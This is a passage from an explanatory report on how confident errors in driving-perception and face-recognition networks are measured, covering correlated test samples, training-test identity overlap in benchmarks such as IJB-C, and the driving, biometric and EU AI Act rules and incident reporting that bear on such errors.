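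Engineers can reduce the number of trials needed by concentrating on difficult scenes. Suppose people pushing bicycles at night appear in 1% of a car's trials. If the network makes no errors in 30,000 independent scenes of this kind, its error rate on them is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. These scenes then contribute less than one error per million trials overall. But this method works only for difficult scenes that engineers have already identified.

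### Why frames and repeated photographs are not separate trials

A camera that records 45 frames a second captures three million in less than 19 hours. That would be enough to support a claimed error rate of one in a million if each frame were an independent trial, but errors tend to persist from one frame to the next.

If a car takes 20 seconds to approach and pass each pedestrian, three million frames cover only about 3,300 encounters. Counting each encounter as one trial, a test without errors shows only that the error rate is below about one in 1,100 encounters. Statisticians can also estimate how many independent frames the recording is worth. If each encounter has m frames and the correlation between errors in any two of them is ρ, the effective number is

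$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 900 frames per encounter and a correlation of only 0.1, three million frames are worth about 33,000 independent ones.

Similar frames cause another problem if they are split between the training and test sets. The network has practically seen the test images before, so its results look better than they should. Abrecht and colleagues cite Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes that avoids this by putting all the images from each city in the same set. They also warn that a secret test set gradually loses its value if developers keep testing new versions of the network on it, because the results influence which version they choose.

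Repeated photographs cause the same problem in face recognition tests. If two women look very alike and each has ten photographs in the test, that one resemblance can produce up to 100 false matches. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured this effect in IJB-C, a widely used benchmark with 3,531 people and about 15.6 million comparisons between different people. They repeatedly resampled people rather than comparisons and measured how much the false match rate varied.

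At a false match rate of one in a million, the IJB-C benchmark provided only as much information as about 2.7 million independent comparisons. The system's 15 false matches were equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. A common guideline in biometrics, the rule of 30, requires at least 30 errors for a reliable estimate, while computer vision researchers often accept ten. IJB-C meets neither requirement at this rate, although researchers routinely publish such results. It supports claims about false match rates down to one in 100,000 under the rule of ten and only one in 10,000 under the rule of 30.

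### People who appear in both training and test sets

Researchers usually collect face photographs from the internet by searching for celebrities' names, so the same people often appear in training and test sets. Earlier studies found that this overlap inflated average accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Dai and colleagues tested whether the effect was larger at the strict thresholds that real systems use.

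Researchers tested a network trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million photographs of about two million people, on a separate collection of 93,431 people. To find people who appeared in both collections, they used a second network, trained on different data, to compare each test face with one photograph of every person in WebFace42M. They set the threshold so that the search would wrongly flag only 0.1% of people who were not in WebFace42M. The search flagged 88.6% of the people in the test collection as appearing in both.

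They then removed the flagged people and merged duplicate entries, which left 10,102 people. The network stayed the same. The table shows the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that score below the threshold.

| False match rate | False non-match rate, everyone | False non-match rate, after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
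| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The smaller number of people does not explain the increase. In 20 random samples of the same size from the full test collection, the false non-match rate at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%.

On a logarithmic scale, about half of the increase at the strictest setting came from a change in the threshold. Training pushes the people in the training set apart, so even the most similar pairs among them get fairly low scores. With everyone included, a threshold of 0.339 was enough to limit false matches to one in a million, but after the removal the threshold had to be 0.527.

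The study reports its main result as missed matches, but the change in threshold matters more for confident errors. An engineer who set the threshold at 0.339 using the original test collection would expect one false match per million comparisons. Among people who were not in the network's training data, that threshold would produce more. A bank or police force could therefore wrongly match more people than its test results indicated.

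The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the largest increase is 11.5 to 17.2 times, and two other networks had increases of 11.3 and 6.6 times. All three were trained on WebFace42M or a related collection. Dai and colleagues changed only the test set, so they did not measure the effect of retraining a network without the overlapping people.

The people who remained may also have been unusual in other ways. They could be less famous, with fewer good photographs, and the random samples would not reveal this. Some could be duplicates, because the researchers merged two entries only if their similarity was above 0.70. An undetected duplicate would count as a false match and raise the threshold. With about 51 million pairs of people, only about 51 high-scoring pairs determine the threshold at one in a million, so even a few duplicates could affect it.

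Training data may still include people from a benchmark after a reported attempt to remove them. WebFace42M's creators listed IJB-C among the benchmarks whose people they had removed from their training data, but the search still flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C as possible overlaps. One annotator checked 100 of these cases by eye and could judge 58. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the researchers estimated that 69% of the flagged people were real overlaps, or about 10% of everyone in the benchmark.

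The choice of photographs can matter even more than overlap. In a new test without overlapping people, the false non-match rate was 18.5% when the test used four random photographs of each person, at a false match rate of one in a million. It was 0.85% with the first four photographs in each person's file, which were more alike. Test results therefore mean little unless the testers describe how they chose the images.

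### What driving standards require

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a broken component, requires manufacturers to look for conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour. They must also show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and monitor their cars in use for new hazards. A persistent confident error, such as labelling a pedestrian "road", falls within the standard's scope. However, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard sets no maximum rate for such errors.

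ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to machine learning. Developers must set safety requirements for the network and its data, then argue from evidence that the network's errors do not create unreasonable risk. Abrecht and colleagues write that the idea of listing safety concerns, including unreliable confidence, helped inspire the document.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Developers have to address missed and false detections, objects outside the network's categories, and failures that affect several components at once, but the standard sets no pass mark for perception errors. They also have to track measurements that would show whether the argument still holds once the cars are in use.

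A safety case can address confident errors directly. Suppose a developer claims that its car will slow down whenever the camera network is "unsure", defined as a score below 0.9. Evidence that the car slows down below 0.9 supports only part of the argument. The developer also needs to show the error rate above 0.9, how long these errors last, and what share of them radar or another independent check catches. An assessor can ask for these figures under any of the three standards, but a weak assessor might accept overall accuracy instead.

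### The UN regulation on automated driving

The United Nations is close to adopting binding rules based on the same approach. Its vehicle standards forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, lists the text as draft regulation 185 and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

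Manufacturers would have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. An approval authority would review the safety case. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

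This choice makes sense because a fixed test covers only situations its designers thought of, and manufacturers can tune their software to pass it. But the safety case lets manufacturers choose much of the evidence, and two approval authorities may demand different amounts. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology is safe.

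The forum also approved a companion document, a global technical regulation, for countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own cars. It has no legal force in a country until that country puts it into national law. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help it decide the US position. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which require manufacturers to supplement tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks (EUR-Lex).

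### Biometric testing standards

The ISO/IEC 19795 series is more specific about what testers should measure. For verification, they report the false match rate and the false non-match rate at the same threshold. For identification, they report the false positive and false negative identification rates, along with the gallery size. They also record how many people took part, how they collected the images and how often the system failed to process an image. The last figure matters because a system can lower its error rates by rejecting difficult photographs before it compares them.

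The series also covers statistical uncertainty, including the 3/n limit and the rule of 30. A tester who follows it would not claim a false match rate of one in a million after a few thousand comparisons. One part describes how to measure differences between demographic groups.

These rules come closest to requiring evidence on confident errors, because a false match is by definition a wrong answer that scored above the threshold. But they do not set a maximum error rate, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They also do not give an investigator the probability that a particular match is correct.

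### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database with a face from surveillance footage, as high-risk. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it. The Act does not define "appropriate" as a number, so a provider could publish a high overall accuracy unless technical standards or regulators require a more useful measure.

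Its rules on human oversight are more direct. The staff who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match, however high its score, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The two-person rule has a broad exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses, which applies if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or detention.

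A separate rule would apply more directly to many of the US wrongful arrests. It bars police who search recorded footage from relying solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. But a line-up built around the match might count as additional evidence, so the rule might not prevent an arrest like Robert Dillon's.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed the duties for biometrics and other stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems built into certain regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

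The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. As passed in 2024, however, it gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A police force could therefore use existing software for several years before the two-person rule applied to it.

The high-risk list also excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, so the two-person rule does not cover a bank's system that mistakes an impostor for a customer. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply to cars either, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval laws.

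### Which rules require evidence

The table compares the rules by what they require on confident errors.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | A process and a safety argument, with evidence the developer chooses |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | A reviewed safety case and monitoring in use |
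| ISO/IEC 19795 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Error rates at a stated threshold, but no maximum |
| AI Act, accuracy | Applies from December 2027 | A stated accuracy level, with no fixed measure |
| AI Act, two-person check | Applies from December 2027, with exceptions | Human confirmation of each match, but no error rate |

Only the biometric testing standards specifically require measuring confident errors. The driving rules can produce equally good evidence if the assessor insists on it, and they cover the whole car, including the planner and the brakes. A fixed limit on network errors would be easier to enforce, but it could reject a safe car whose radar catches the camera's mistakes and approve an unsafe one whose few errors all involve pedestrians.

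### What incident reports leave out

Regulators also learn about confident errors from incidents. In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The order does not cover errors that a driver corrects in time to avoid a crash. Companies do not have to include the network's confidence scores or say how far their cars drove in similar conditions, so regulators cannot use the reports to work out how often confident errors occur or how often they cause crashes.

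Even crashes that the order covers may go unreported. In its investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility, NHTSA concluded that gaps in the company's data could have led to under-reporting. If a company does not label glare in its records, it cannot reliably find the crashes in which glare blinded the cameras. The nine crashes that NHTSA listed are therefore a minimum.

Reports can also arrive late. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months afterwards.

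In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect crash reports for another three years, with simpler requirements that focus on the most safety-critical information. This reduces the work for companies and may make serious cases easier to find. But minor crashes are more common than serious ones, so reports of minor crashes could reveal a new fault before it kills someone.

False face matches are even harder to count. The United States has no national system that requires police to report them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful arrest might qualify, but a false match that an officer notices and discards would not.

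The Act's record-keeping rules could help fill this gap. For remote biometric identification, the system's logs must include the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The list does not include the similarity score or the reviewers' decision. If police forces also recorded both, regulators could calculate how many high-scoring matches the reviewers rejected.
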